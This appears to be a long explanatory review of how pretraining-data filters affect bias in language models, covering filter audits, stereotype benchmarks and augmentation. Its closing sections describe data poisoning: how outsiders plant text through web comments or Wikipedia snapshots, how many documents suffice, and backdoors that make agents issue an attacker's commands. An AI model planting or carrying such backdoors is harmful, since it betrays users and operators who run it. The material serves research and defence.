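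Among the pretraining filters, the sexual-vocabulary list accounts for nearly all of the extra flagging of transgender people and women. The slur list showed a slight difference in the opposite direction, which the researchers attribute to its lack of vocabulary about transgender people. All three guardrails flagged transgender people more often than cisgender people, and women more often than men, even though different organisations built them using different definitions of harm. A developer who uses a guardrail to check a filter's decisions may therefore find that the two agree when both are wrong.

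HateBERT flagged almost nothing here but nearly a third of the harmless slang in SLAyiNG. The two studies used differently trained versions of the model, so readers learn very little from a report that a developer "filtered with HateBERT" unless it gives the version and threshold.

#### What the percentages measure

According to the paper's description of its method, these figures cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they are not removal rates. The rate of 76.8% therefore means that, among flagged sentences mentioning a transgender person, the sexual-vocabulary list had flagged about three in four.

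The share of flagged sentences that were flagged by a particular list can differ between groups even when the list removes sentences about each group at nearly the same rate. Suppose, in an invented example, that a corpus has 10,000 sentences about transgender people and 10,000 about cisgender people, and the filters flag 500 of the first and 800 of the second. If the sexual-vocabulary list flagged 76.8% of the 500 and 48.5% of the 800, it would remove 384 sentences about transgender people and 388 about cisgender people.

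The description of the method may also be inexact. If every sentence counted had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' percentages for any group would add up to at least 100, but for cisgender people they add up to about 77. The audit is good evidence that systems treat the groups differently, but it doesn't show how much text about each group a developer would lose.

In a companion study, *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) used the same archive to count how many mentions of named people each filter would remove. The sexual-vocabulary list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from what the researchers call post-colonial backgrounds, the figures were 3.0% and 1.6%. The share removed was nearly twice as large for women as for men, but the great majority of mentions survived. Some of the gap reflects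 what the pages contained, since pornographic actor was the occupation the filters removed most often among Western women.

Quality filters had a much larger effect, in the opposite direction. One filter modelled on pages popular on Reddit removed about 45% of mentions of Western men and 33% of mentions of Western women. It also kept 69.3% of the sentences that the blocklists and toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. A curator who audits only the toxicity filter would miss most of the removed mentions.

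#### The Central American figure

The sexual-vocabulary list flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans. The cause is unknown because Stranisci and colleagues don't report which words or websites produced this result. Two of the guardrails also flagged almost all of these sentences, while the slur list and the toxicity classifiers flagged few. Adult websites that repeat a nationality as a category label would produce this pattern, and the United Nations regions used in the study place Mexico in Central America.

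The seventeen regions had only 9,975 sentences in total, so a few hundred near-identical ones could determine the result for a region. The reported margins of error assume that every sentence is independent, so they would be far too narrow if many came from the same site. A list of matched words and source websites would show whether this happened. Until someone publishes one, the figure is poor evidence that filters remove ordinary writing about Central America.

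#### What human readers would keep

Two linguistics students working as interns read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by a filter and 91.3% of those flagged by a guardrail. One sentence that the Dolma classifier flagged only described how clinicians examine a wart.

The students gave the same answer 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46, which is usually considered moderate. The researchers chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed, so 88.5% is not the error rate for everything the filters flag.

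The students were also generous about what was acceptable. They kept an advertisement for call girls, which all three guardrails had flagged, because removing it might leave sex workers unrepresented. Many developers would be happy to remove it. The C4 rule removes whole documents, so one flagged sentence can remove a long, useful page, and judging sentences alone doesn't measure that loss.

### How to audit a filter

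Outsiders can rarely audit a commercial filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most recent ones don't provide the code or data needed to reproduce the filtering. A developer can audit its own filter much more thoroughly, provided the pipeline keeps the removed text and records which rule removed each document. The auditor can then draw random samples of the removed and kept documents. Testing each rule alone and then the whole pipeline is useful because two rules may remove the same pages.

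The next step is to compare removal rates by group, counting every document that entered the filter, not just those a rule flagged. No method of assigning documents to groups is reliable by itself. Dialect software misclassifies lists of rappers as African American English, "about" pages cover only people who write them, and searching for identity words finds text about a group instead of text by it. Using two methods and having readers check a sample of each method's results guards against the worst errors. Counting websites as well as documents stops a single large site from determining a group's result.

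People from the affected groups should then judge samples of the removed and the kept documents, without knowing which are which. About 100 documents per sample give a margin of error of at most 10 percentage points, and about 400 give 5. If the filter removed a share R of the group's documents, and readers found a share h₁ of the removed sample and h₂ of the kept sample to be harmless, the false positive rate for the group is

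f = R h₁ / (R h₁ + (1 − R) h₂).

For example, a filter might remove 10% of a group's pages. If readers find half of the removed pages and 98% of the kept ones harmless, the filter wrongly removes about 5.4% of the group's harmless pages. Comparing this rate between groups separates the filter's mistakes from differences in what the pages contain.

Readers from the same group will not always agree. The three native speakers in Deas and colleagues' study agreed no better than chance on whether a text reinforced stereotypes. Veloso and colleagues gave 33 volunteers 20 sentences each and had two people read half of the batches to measure disagreement. Auditors should report such disagreement and tell readers what to assume about the author, since that assumption changed most of the answers in Dorn and colleagues' test.

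To adjust the rule, the developer can rank its words or score ranges by how many harmless documents each one removed. Some mistakes are easy to correct. The phrases "married to" and "of white" were among the most common matches for the slur list in Stranisci and Hardmeier's study. Other corrections also bring back documents the filter was meant to remove. In Dodge and colleagues' sample, 36% of the removed documents mentioning "gay" were harmless, so exempting such documents from the blocklist would bring back 64 offensive or sexual documents for every 36 harmless ones.

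Sending those documents to a second classifier would work better. If it caught 90% of the harmful documents and wrongly rejected 10% of the harmless ones, then of every 100 it checked, it would readmit about 32 harmless documents and 6 harmful ones.

The developer should check that estimate by having readers judge a fresh sample of the documents the new rule readmits, not the sample used to design it. The readers should also record whom the harmful documents target, because some may abuse the group that the change was meant to help. In this example, about one readmitted document in six is harmful, so a million readmitted documents would include roughly 165,000 harmful ones.

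## Whether filtered data produces less biased models

Toxicity filters that reduce a base model's abusive output also make it worse at predicting text, especially text by and about some minorities. Quality filters have had no consistent effect on stereotypes. Removing hateful text doesn't stop a model from picking up the political leaning of the text that remains.

Direct evidence on whether filtering data reduces bias in models is scarce. The best test is to train models from scratch on differently filtered corpora, keep everything else the same, and compare the models' biases. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) did this with toxicity filters. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on 25 corpora, which differed in their sources and quality filters but not in toxicity filters. Most other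 researchers take an existing model and train it further on altered text. This takes much less compute, but the model already has whatever biases it learned before. Audits like the one by Stranisci and colleagues measure only the data, so they can't show what a model would learn from it.

### Tests for stereotypes

CrowS-Pairs is a set of paired sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks". The score is the share of pairs in which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more probable, after adjusting for length:

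score = (number of pairs where log P(stereotyped) / length > log P(other) / length) / (number of pairs).

StereoSet works in much the same way, but adds a nonsensical third option to check that the model understands the sentence at all.

A CrowS-Pairs score of 50% is not a reliable sign of neutrality, although *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026), a study of model compression, describes it as the ideal score, indicating no systematic preference either way. Yahia and colleagues report that a model with 1 billion weights scored 43.6% overall and 21.5% on pairs about sexual orientation before it had any training. An untrained model can't have learned stereotypes, so these scores presumably reflect the length and wording of the sentences.

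An overall score can also hide strong preferences in opposite directions. Across the 25 corpora, the models averaged 74.7% on pairs about disability and 43.1% on pairs about sexual orientation. Results for single categories are noisy too. Only 72 pairs concern physical appearance. Scores on them varied by 19 percentage points among ten models that differed only in random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training text.

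BBQ, another common test, asks questions. In one example, a janitor and a scientist discuss how they came to their jobs, and the model must say which of them failed classes in high school. One version of the story doesn't contain the answer, so the model should say that it can't tell. Another version does. The bias score is

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that name a person) − 1,

which is 0 if the model picks stereotyped and unstereotyped answers equally often, and 1 if it always picks the stereotyped one. When the story lacks the answer, Yahia and colleagues multiply s by the share of questions the model got wrong. Suppose that a model answers 100 such questions, says it can't tell 60 times, and names the stereotyped person 30 times and the other person 10 times. Then s is 0.5 and the final score is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

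*Debias-SparseGPT* instead reports how often the model answers that it can't tell, so BBQ scores from different papers may not be comparable. A model that gave this answer every time would look perfectly unbiased but would fail every question with a clear answer. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) points out that BBQ has correct answers, unlike CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, so researchers can check a model's accuracy as well as its bias. However, BBQ works poorly on small base models. Yahia and colleagues found that some strongly preferred particular answer letters, such as A or B, which can bring the bias score close to zero whatever stereotypes the model has learned.

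### Tests for hostility and unequal performance

To measure hostility, researchers usually give a model the beginning of a text, often one that mentions a group, and run a toxicity classifier on the continuation. The classifier's mistakes therefore affect the results. In Welbl and colleagues' tests, 30.2% of the continuations that the Perspective API scored above 0.5 after strict filtering contained the word "gay". Human readers judged most of the high-scoring continuations from models filtered this way to be harmless. The classifier can also give low scores to stereotypes that are expressed politely.

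The lower a model's loss on a group's writing, the better it predicts that writing. Some text is harder for any model to predict, so the useful comparison is between a filtered and an unfiltered model on the same text. Welbl and colleagues' unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 per token on tweets classed as African American English and 4.77 on tweets classed as White-aligned English.

A large rise in loss is a warning sign, but a small one does not prove that a model treats groups equally. Welbl and colleagues demonstrated this mathematically for software that screens a model's output. If the software accepts every possible text with a probability of at least ε, the loss on a text of n tokens can rise by no more than

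−ln(ε) / n per token.

Suppose an output filter blocks 99% of what the model writes about female actors. The system would hardly ever produce such text, yet the loss per token on a 100-token text would rise by at most 4.6 / 100, or 0.046. The proof doesn't cover filters applied to training data, but Welbl and colleagues advise the same caution with them.

### Toxicity filters and minority language

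Welbl and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion weights on C4 and on three versions of it filtered further with the Perspective API, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. For harmless prompts, the strictest filter reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 44% to 17%.

The models also became worse at predicting text in general, and the strictest filter raised loss about as much as cutting the model to a third of its size. Loss rose more on text about some groups than others. Before filtering, it was almost identical on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised it more on the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterward. Loss also rose more on tweets in African American English than on those in White-aligned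 English, which widened an existing gap.

It is less clear whether filtering widened the gap in hostile output. The researchers used tweets in both dialects as prompts and measured the chance of at least one toxic continuation.

| Model | African American English prompts | White-aligned English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 72% | 59% |
| Strictest filter | 22% | 14% |

The gap narrowed from 13 percentage points to 8, but the ratio between the dialects rose from about 1.2 to 1.6. Human readers rated 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect. On a scale from 0 to 1, average toxicity fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for the African American English prompts and from 0.10 to 0.04 for the others. The differences between dialects were within the margin of error. Filtering therefore seems to have reduced hostile output for both dialects while making the model worse at predicting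 one of them in particular.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found a similar drawback in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, none of which involved filtering the pretraining corpus. One fine-tuned the model on harmless comments, two steered it away from toxic text during generation, and one generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

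A higher perplexity means that a model predicts text less well. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so these are rises in loss of about 0.74 and 1.46 per token.

The dialect comparison paired each tweet in African American English with an equivalent in White-aligned English, so differences in subject can't explain the results. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions, and the ratio rose to almost 400 as the researchers strengthened the other steering method. Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 prompts with the original model's. The detoxified models drifted off topic more often when the prompt was in African American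 English.

Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments that all four methods rely on. Annotators who don't know the dialect may mistake it for abuse. Because many abusive comments target minorities, a classifier can also learn to treat the names of minority groups as signs of toxicity. A pretraining filter trained on such labels would have the same problem. Some of the damage may come from a mismatch between the comments used to detoxify the models and the tweets used to test them, but that wouldn't explain why the damage was so much worse for one dialect.

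### Quality filters and stereotypes

Yahia and colleagues tested models from DataDecide, a public collection built for comparing training data. Each model has about 1 billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The table shows how often some of these models preferred the stereotyped sentence. Falcon, DCLM-Baseline and Dolma are web-based corpora, and the indented rows show subsets of the corpus above them.

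| Training data | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon plus other Common Crawl pages | 56.1% | 61.7% |
| – best 10% by a general quality classifier | 59.8% | 63.7% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| – best 10% by the same classifier | 57.3% | 62.9% |
| – best 10% by an educational-quality classifier | 55.4% | 60.3% |
| – best 3% by an educational-quality classifier | 52.0% | 60.0% |
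| Dolma | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| – without Reddit | 56.3% | 60.4% |

The general quality classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another. Some of this could be chance. Among the ten models that differed only in their random seed, the standard deviation on CrowS-Pairs was 1.21 points. The difference between two such models would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so a gap of up to about 3.4 points would be unsurprising. The fall is well within that range and the rise is barely outside it. The ten models were smaller than those in the table, so this is only a rough guide.

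The 7.2-point fall with the strictest educational filter is harder to dismiss, and the looser version of the filter also lowered the score. But the strictest filter lowered the StereoSet score by only about two points. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu, which applies the same classifier to other web pages, scored 57.2% on CrowS-Pairs. The strictest filter's low score may also partly reflect less exposure to everyday language, since the untrained model scored below 50%.

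Deas and colleagues found almost no African American English in FineWeb-Edu, so a developer who chose the educational filter for its stereotype score might produce a model that understands the dialect poorly. Yahia and colleagues did not measure performance by dialect, so this is an inference.

Removing Reddit made almost no difference to the overall scores. It brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes a mainly Dutch and English corpus that excludes Reddit in the hope of reducing harmful bias and offensive content. Excluding Reddit may well reduce offensive output, which CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet don't measure, but the Dolma comparison gives little reason to expect fewer stereotypes.

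One reason why filters have so little effect may be that stereotypes are spread throughout ordinary text. Yahia and colleagues measured how strongly two words u and v go together in a corpus using pointwise mutual information,

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) P(v))],

which is positive when the words appear near each other more often than chance would predict. Models tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence when its words had the stronger association in their own training data. This preference emerged early, within the first 7% of pretraining for one model, at about the time the model was learning basic language skills. A filter that removes insults leaves most such associations in place, because a sentence linking women with nursing contains nothing offensive.

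### Political leaning

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-toxic text can pass on political views to a model. They built six corpora of news articles and Reddit posts from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sources, and used a classifier to remove text that might be hateful. They then further trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a small model that fills in missing words, on each corpus.

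To measure political leaning, they used the political compass test, a questionnaire with 62 statements. It gives a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10, with negative scores for liberal or left-wing views. For RoBERTa, they left a blank in a sentence responding to each statement and compared the probabilities the model assigned to filling it with words such as "agree" and "disagree". For GPT-2, a classifier judged whether the model's written response agreed with the statement.

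The models generally shifted towards the politics of their new training data. The largest change came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit posts changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 on average, while news changed it by 0.64. Training on more partisan text for longer did not push the model to the extremes.

Critics of the political compass test say that its statements are vague, its scoring is unclear, and it concentrates on Western debates. A score also doesn't show whether a model would treat users with different politics differently. Feng and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation.

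The version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 out of 100 at detecting hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.0 for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts. For hate speech against white people, the right-leaning Reddit version scored higher, at 86.9 compared with 86.2. The researchers describe left-leaning models as better at protecting minorities and right-leaning ones as better at protecting dominant groups, but the results don't fully fit that pattern. For hate speech against men, the version trained on right-leaning news did best of the four partisan models and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts did worst. Most of these gaps are small, and the scores for individual groups have no margins of error.

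Feng and colleagues found that left-leaning models were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones when detecting misinformation, while right-leaning models did the opposite. A toxicity filter can't correct this, since they had already removed text that looked hateful. A developer could also filter out political opinion, but they warn that this risks censorship and excluding people from political life.

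They suggest combining the partisan models. The combination had an accuracy of 90.9% on misinformation, averaged over true and false statements, compared with 88.6% for the best partisan model. Combining models often improves accuracy regardless of their politics, so a fair test would compare this result with a combination of models that share the same politics.

### Balancing and rewriting text

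Developers can also try to reduce bias by adding text. In counterfactual augmentation, software copies sentences that mention one group and swaps in another, so "the engineer finished his report" also appears as "the engineer finished her report". If a corpus has 800 sentences about male engineers and 200 about female ones, adding a swapped copy of each gives 1,000 of both, so the word "engineer" no longer predicts a man. But swapping can produce false statements about real people or ungrammatical sentences. It also changes only how often the corpus mentions women, and adds nothing women wrote.

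In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) combined augmentation with a filter for explicit stereotypes. In examples covering gender, religion and age, their software reduced both stereotypes and unequal representation in the text. They then fine-tuned several models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights on the resulting text, but the models did not consistently improve on bias tests. The paper also cites earlier research in which augmentation tended to hide a model's bias instead of removing it, and had little effect after fine-tuning for a particular task.

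Görge and colleagues also criticise researchers who test such methods by comparing a model fine-tuned on debiased text with the original model. Fine-tuning can change a bias score whatever the text contains, so the proper comparison is with a model fine-tuned on the same text before debiasing.

Synthetic text gives a developer more control over content, but it can carry strong biases of its own. In *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) describe a synthetic corpus of 540 billion tokens in ten Indian languages. They measured bias in the Hindi text with the Word Embedding Association Test. For this test, software represents each word as a list of numbers based on the company it keeps in the corpus. A word's association, a, is its average similarity to one set of words, such as positive ones, minus its average similarity to an opposing set. For two groups of words X and Y,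 the effect size is

d = (mean a for X − mean a for Y) / (standard deviation of a across both groups).

Zero means no difference between the groups, and Manoj and colleagues treat values above about 1 as strong stereotypes.

In synthetic Hindi text written in the style of a textbook, the effect size for religious bias was 1.14, compared with 1.43 in the web pages that models used as source material. Turning the web pages into synthetic text produced this fall without any step aimed at bias. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced about 20 biased passages for each religious term with text that reversed the stereotype, but the effect size fell only from 1.34 to 1.29. The starting figure of 1.34 differs from the 1.14 for the same style of text, so the two experiments probably used different samples.

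Even the small improvement is questionable, because the replacement passages associated Islam with positive qualities and Hinduism with negative ones. The effect size measures only the difference between the groups, so making the text more hostile to Hindus would lower it, just as making it kinder to Muslims would. Other biases remained strong, including an effect size of 1.58 for gender in stories and 1.73 for religion in how-to guides. These results describe only the corpus, because the researchers tested the general abilities of the language models they trained on the synthetic text, but not their biases.

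### Filtering or later training?

Yahia and colleagues argue that reducing bias requires changes during pretraining, because fine-tuning left stereotypes largely intact. They compared three small models before and after fine-tuning, measuring how much higher a probability each assigned to stereotyped sentences than to their counterparts. For race, this gap fell by 2–4%. For professions, it rose by 14% and 10% in two models and fell by 9% in the third.

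The evidence doesn't fully support their argument. The fine-tuning was general training for chat models, so a method aimed at stereotypes might do better. They also compared 25 corpora and found no pretraining recipe that reliably reduced stereotypes. And a chat model may have learned not to express a stereotype when a user asks a question, even if it still assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence. CrowS-Pairs wouldn't detect this.

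Measures applied after pretraining can reduce hostile output more than filtering the training data does. Welbl and colleagues also had their unfiltered model generate up to four continuations and kept the first that a classifier judged harmless. This cut the chance of a toxic result from harmless prompts, again over 25 attempts, from 44% to 5%. The strictest training filter cut it to 17%, and using both methods cut it to 1%. In Li, Chen and colleagues' 4chan experiment, preference training worked better when the corpus had included some abuse, which is another reason not to rely on filtering alone.

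Neither approach corrects a model's poor performance on a minority dialect, and Xu and colleagues found that detoxifying a finished model can make that performance worse. Welbl and colleagues suggest that less biased classifiers might reduce toxicity without this side effect, but they did not train a model on text filtered with one.

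## How planted text reaches pretraining data and how much is needed

Most of the harmful text in a web crawl was written for human readers, but in data poisoning an attacker plants text to change how a model behaves. Filters for toxicity or weapons knowledge are not designed to catch such text. The seriousness of the threat depends on how much planted text gets into a corpus and how much is needed to change the model's behaviour.

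### What an outside attacker controls

Security researchers start from a threat model, a list of what an attacker can and can't do. Here the attacker is an outsider who can publish text on the web but can't access the developer's computers. The attacker can't control which pages the crawler copies, which documents the filters keep, when they are used in training or how the developer fine-tunes the model afterwards. Someone who can alter a fine-tuning dataset has much more control and poses a separate problem.

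In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten popular datasets and found weaknesses that would let an outsider guarantee that chosen material appeared in them. The contents of many of these datasets could change over time, so a developer could download something different from what the dataset's creators had seen. The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind at the time.

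They also conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the copies that developers download. The effect on a whole corpus depends on how much of it comes from Wikipedia. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) considered a corpus that is 4.3% Wikipedia and calculated that an attacker could alter up to 0.27% of it. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply only 0.04% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens, so the same calculation gives about 0.0026%, which is still about 154 million tokens because the corpus is so large.

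### From a percentage to a number

Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether text planted in pretraining data still affects a model after further training turns it into a chatbot. They pretrained models with 0.6 billion to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, including 100 million planted tokens (0.1%). They then turned the models into chatbots through supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data.

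The researchers tried to plant four behaviours. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger was meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat the private instructions in its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favour one product over another, or state a false fact as true, for every user.

Three of the four still had a measurable effect after the clean training. Some models with the gibberish backdoor produced gibberish for every prompt that contained the trigger, but their answers to other prompts looked no different from a clean model's. The backdoor for harmful requests didn't survive. Its trigger often made answers incoherent but didn't consistently make them less safe. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models, which had trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, may have been too weak to give a coherent harmful answer.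 When the researchers planted less text, the gibberish backdoor still clearly persisted at 0.001% of the corpus, or 1 million tokens.

Stating the amount of planted text an attack needs as a percentage implies that the amount grows with the corpus. If an attacker needs 0.001% of the text, a developer who trains on ten times as much forces the attacker to plant ten times as much, so a larger corpus would help protect the model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by keeping the number of planted documents fixed as the corpus grew.

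The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to plant a gibberish backdoor. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

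The researchers tested the backdoor by having each model continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the results. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 planted documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The effect was weakest in the smallest model.

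The share of planted text in these corpora was tiny, and it shrank as the models grew. If n documents of average length ℓ go into a corpus of D tokens, the share is

s = nℓ / D.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows how many documents an attacker would need to keep planted text at the same share of the training data as for the smallest model.

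| Model | Corpus | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion weights | 40 billion tokens | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion weights | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The largest model needed only 250 planted documents, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If the required number depended on the share of planted documents in the training data, the largest model would have needed about 5,400.

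Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. Another possible reason is that ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them adds no loss terms that directly contradict the planted ones. But they change the same weights, so they can still weaken the backdoor indirectly.

The result also held for a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German instead of producing gibberish. In this second experiment, the researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights. They varied the planted share of the new training text from 0.1% to 5%, but the backdoor's success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had been trained on. Whether the model had completed a quarter, half or nearly all of its original training beforehand also made little difference. The researchers found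 much the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

### Would 250 documents be enough for a leading model?

This is untested, and Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 200 times as many weights as the largest model in the experiment. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 250 such documents would make up about one token in 14 million. The evidence does not show that 250 documents can compromise every language model.

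Leading developers also train on more text relative to model size. Souly and colleagues trained no model from scratch on more than about 40 tokens per weight, whereas the smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on nearly 850. Their 13-billion-weight model's corpus had one planted document for roughly every billion tokens. The same number spread through Olmo 3's corpus would be one for every 24 billion. When the researchers continued training their German-switching model on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, so longer gaps might let the effect of one planted document fade before the model reaches the next. If larger models learn from fewer examples, that would work in the opposite direction. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

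It is also uncertain whether planted behaviour survives the training that follows pretraining. Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 models through realistic safety training. As a stand-in, they fine-tuned the German-switching model on 2,000 examples in which the question was in German and the answer in English, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. But these examples targeted exactly the behaviour they had planted. A developer can do the same for behaviour that safety training already covers, such as complying with harmful requests, but would find it much harder for behaviour they have no reason to expect.

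Gibberish is also an easy target. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had more difficulty planting backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safety training.

### How much planted text survives curation

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to find a way to get documents in, and Anthropic considers this a bigger obstacle than the number of documents needed, and the main one overall. Until recently, researchers had mostly assumed that some planted text would reach the training data.

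Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tried to estimate how much. They looked at text that outsiders add to other people's web pages, mainly reader comments, and split its path into three steps:

P(included) = P(page is open) × P(text is captured, if the page is open) × P(page is kept, if the text is captured).

For the first step, they scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments in the archived copies with short planted passages, without posting anything on live sites. They then ran the pages through the extraction software and filters used for Olmo 3's corpus. The extraction software captured 71.9% of the planted comments.

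The filters then removed most of the pages. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8%, the language filters kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Multiplied together, these rates leave 5.5%. A step for removing duplicate documents made no difference. The complete estimate is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Of the pages that kept their original comments, 7.2% survived, so nearly all the loss came from the ordinary losses that affect any web page, not from filters detecting the planted text.

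The 0.13% is the chance that an attempt to add text to a randomly chosen page gets that text into the corpus. At that rate, getting 250 pages into the corpus would take about 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. An attacker would probably have a higher success rate, because they could skip pages without comments. For pages with comments, the estimate is 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 4%.

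Other assumptions make the estimate too high. A comment section in a page's code doesn't show that the site would accept a stranger's text, or that moderators and spam filters would leave it up. The simulation also assumes that the crawler copies the page after the text has appeared. It covers only one set of data filters, so a developer using different ones could get a quite different result.

The comparison with 250 documents also has a weakness, because the planted comments were much shorter. They averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments would contain only about 3% as much planted text, and neither study tested whether that would be enough.

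Graf and colleagues also found that planting text through online adverts does not work, because Common Crawl saves the page before the adverts load. Rewriting the pages with a model removed planted gibberish but kept about two thirds of the planted claims that one company is better than another. The researchers expect the risk to be greater in less common languages, where the same amount of planted text makes up a larger share of the available text.

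### Planting commands in an agent

A backdoor in a chatbot produces bad text, but one in an agent that can run commands on its user's computer could give an attacker control of the machine. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether text planted in pretraining data could create such a backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*.

The researchers trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text. Planted documents made up 0.1% of the corpus, or 100 million tokens in roughly half a million documents. They then turned each model into an agent with supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. To test the agents, they sent requests containing the trigger and checked whether the agents issued the attacker's command.

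They ran each agent 32 times on each of 995 requests. By their main measure, the attacker succeeds on a request if at least one of the 32 attempts contained the command. They argue that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. They also report the single-attempt rate, the share of all attempts that contained the command. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the lowest and highest single-attempt rates in brackets.

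| Model | Any of 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |

The two measures can differ enormously. If every attempt had the same independent probability q of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − q)³².

A backdoor that works 2% of the time would then score 48% on the main measure. For the largest model, q is about one half, and the formula gives almost 100%. The actual figure was 92.7%, so about 7% of the requests never produced the command in 32 attempts, and the risk must vary considerably between requests. The single-attempt rate better indicates what happens when one user makes one such request, while the 32-attempt rate is more relevant to an organisation that runs an agent repeatedly.

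The 92.7% is also the highest of four results for the largest model. Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger with two styles of planted document, and the other three combinations scored 10.5%, 3.2% and 0.0% on the same measure. The combination that scored 10.5% had a single-attempt rate of only 1.8%. The more effective style of document also contained less that a filter could recognise, which is a problem for curators.

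Ordinary testing would have missed the backdoor. The poisoned agents never issued the command on a standard set of clean tasks, and they issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts when given the test requests without the trigger. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on tests of general ability, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

The researchers also tried smaller amounts of planted text with the combination that had scored 10.5%, training the largest model once at each level. In the run they used for comparison, 0.1% of the corpus was planted and the any-of-32 rate was 20.0%. The rate fell to 0.8% with a tenth as much planted text and was 1.4% with 1/200 as much. They attribute the slight rise to chance.

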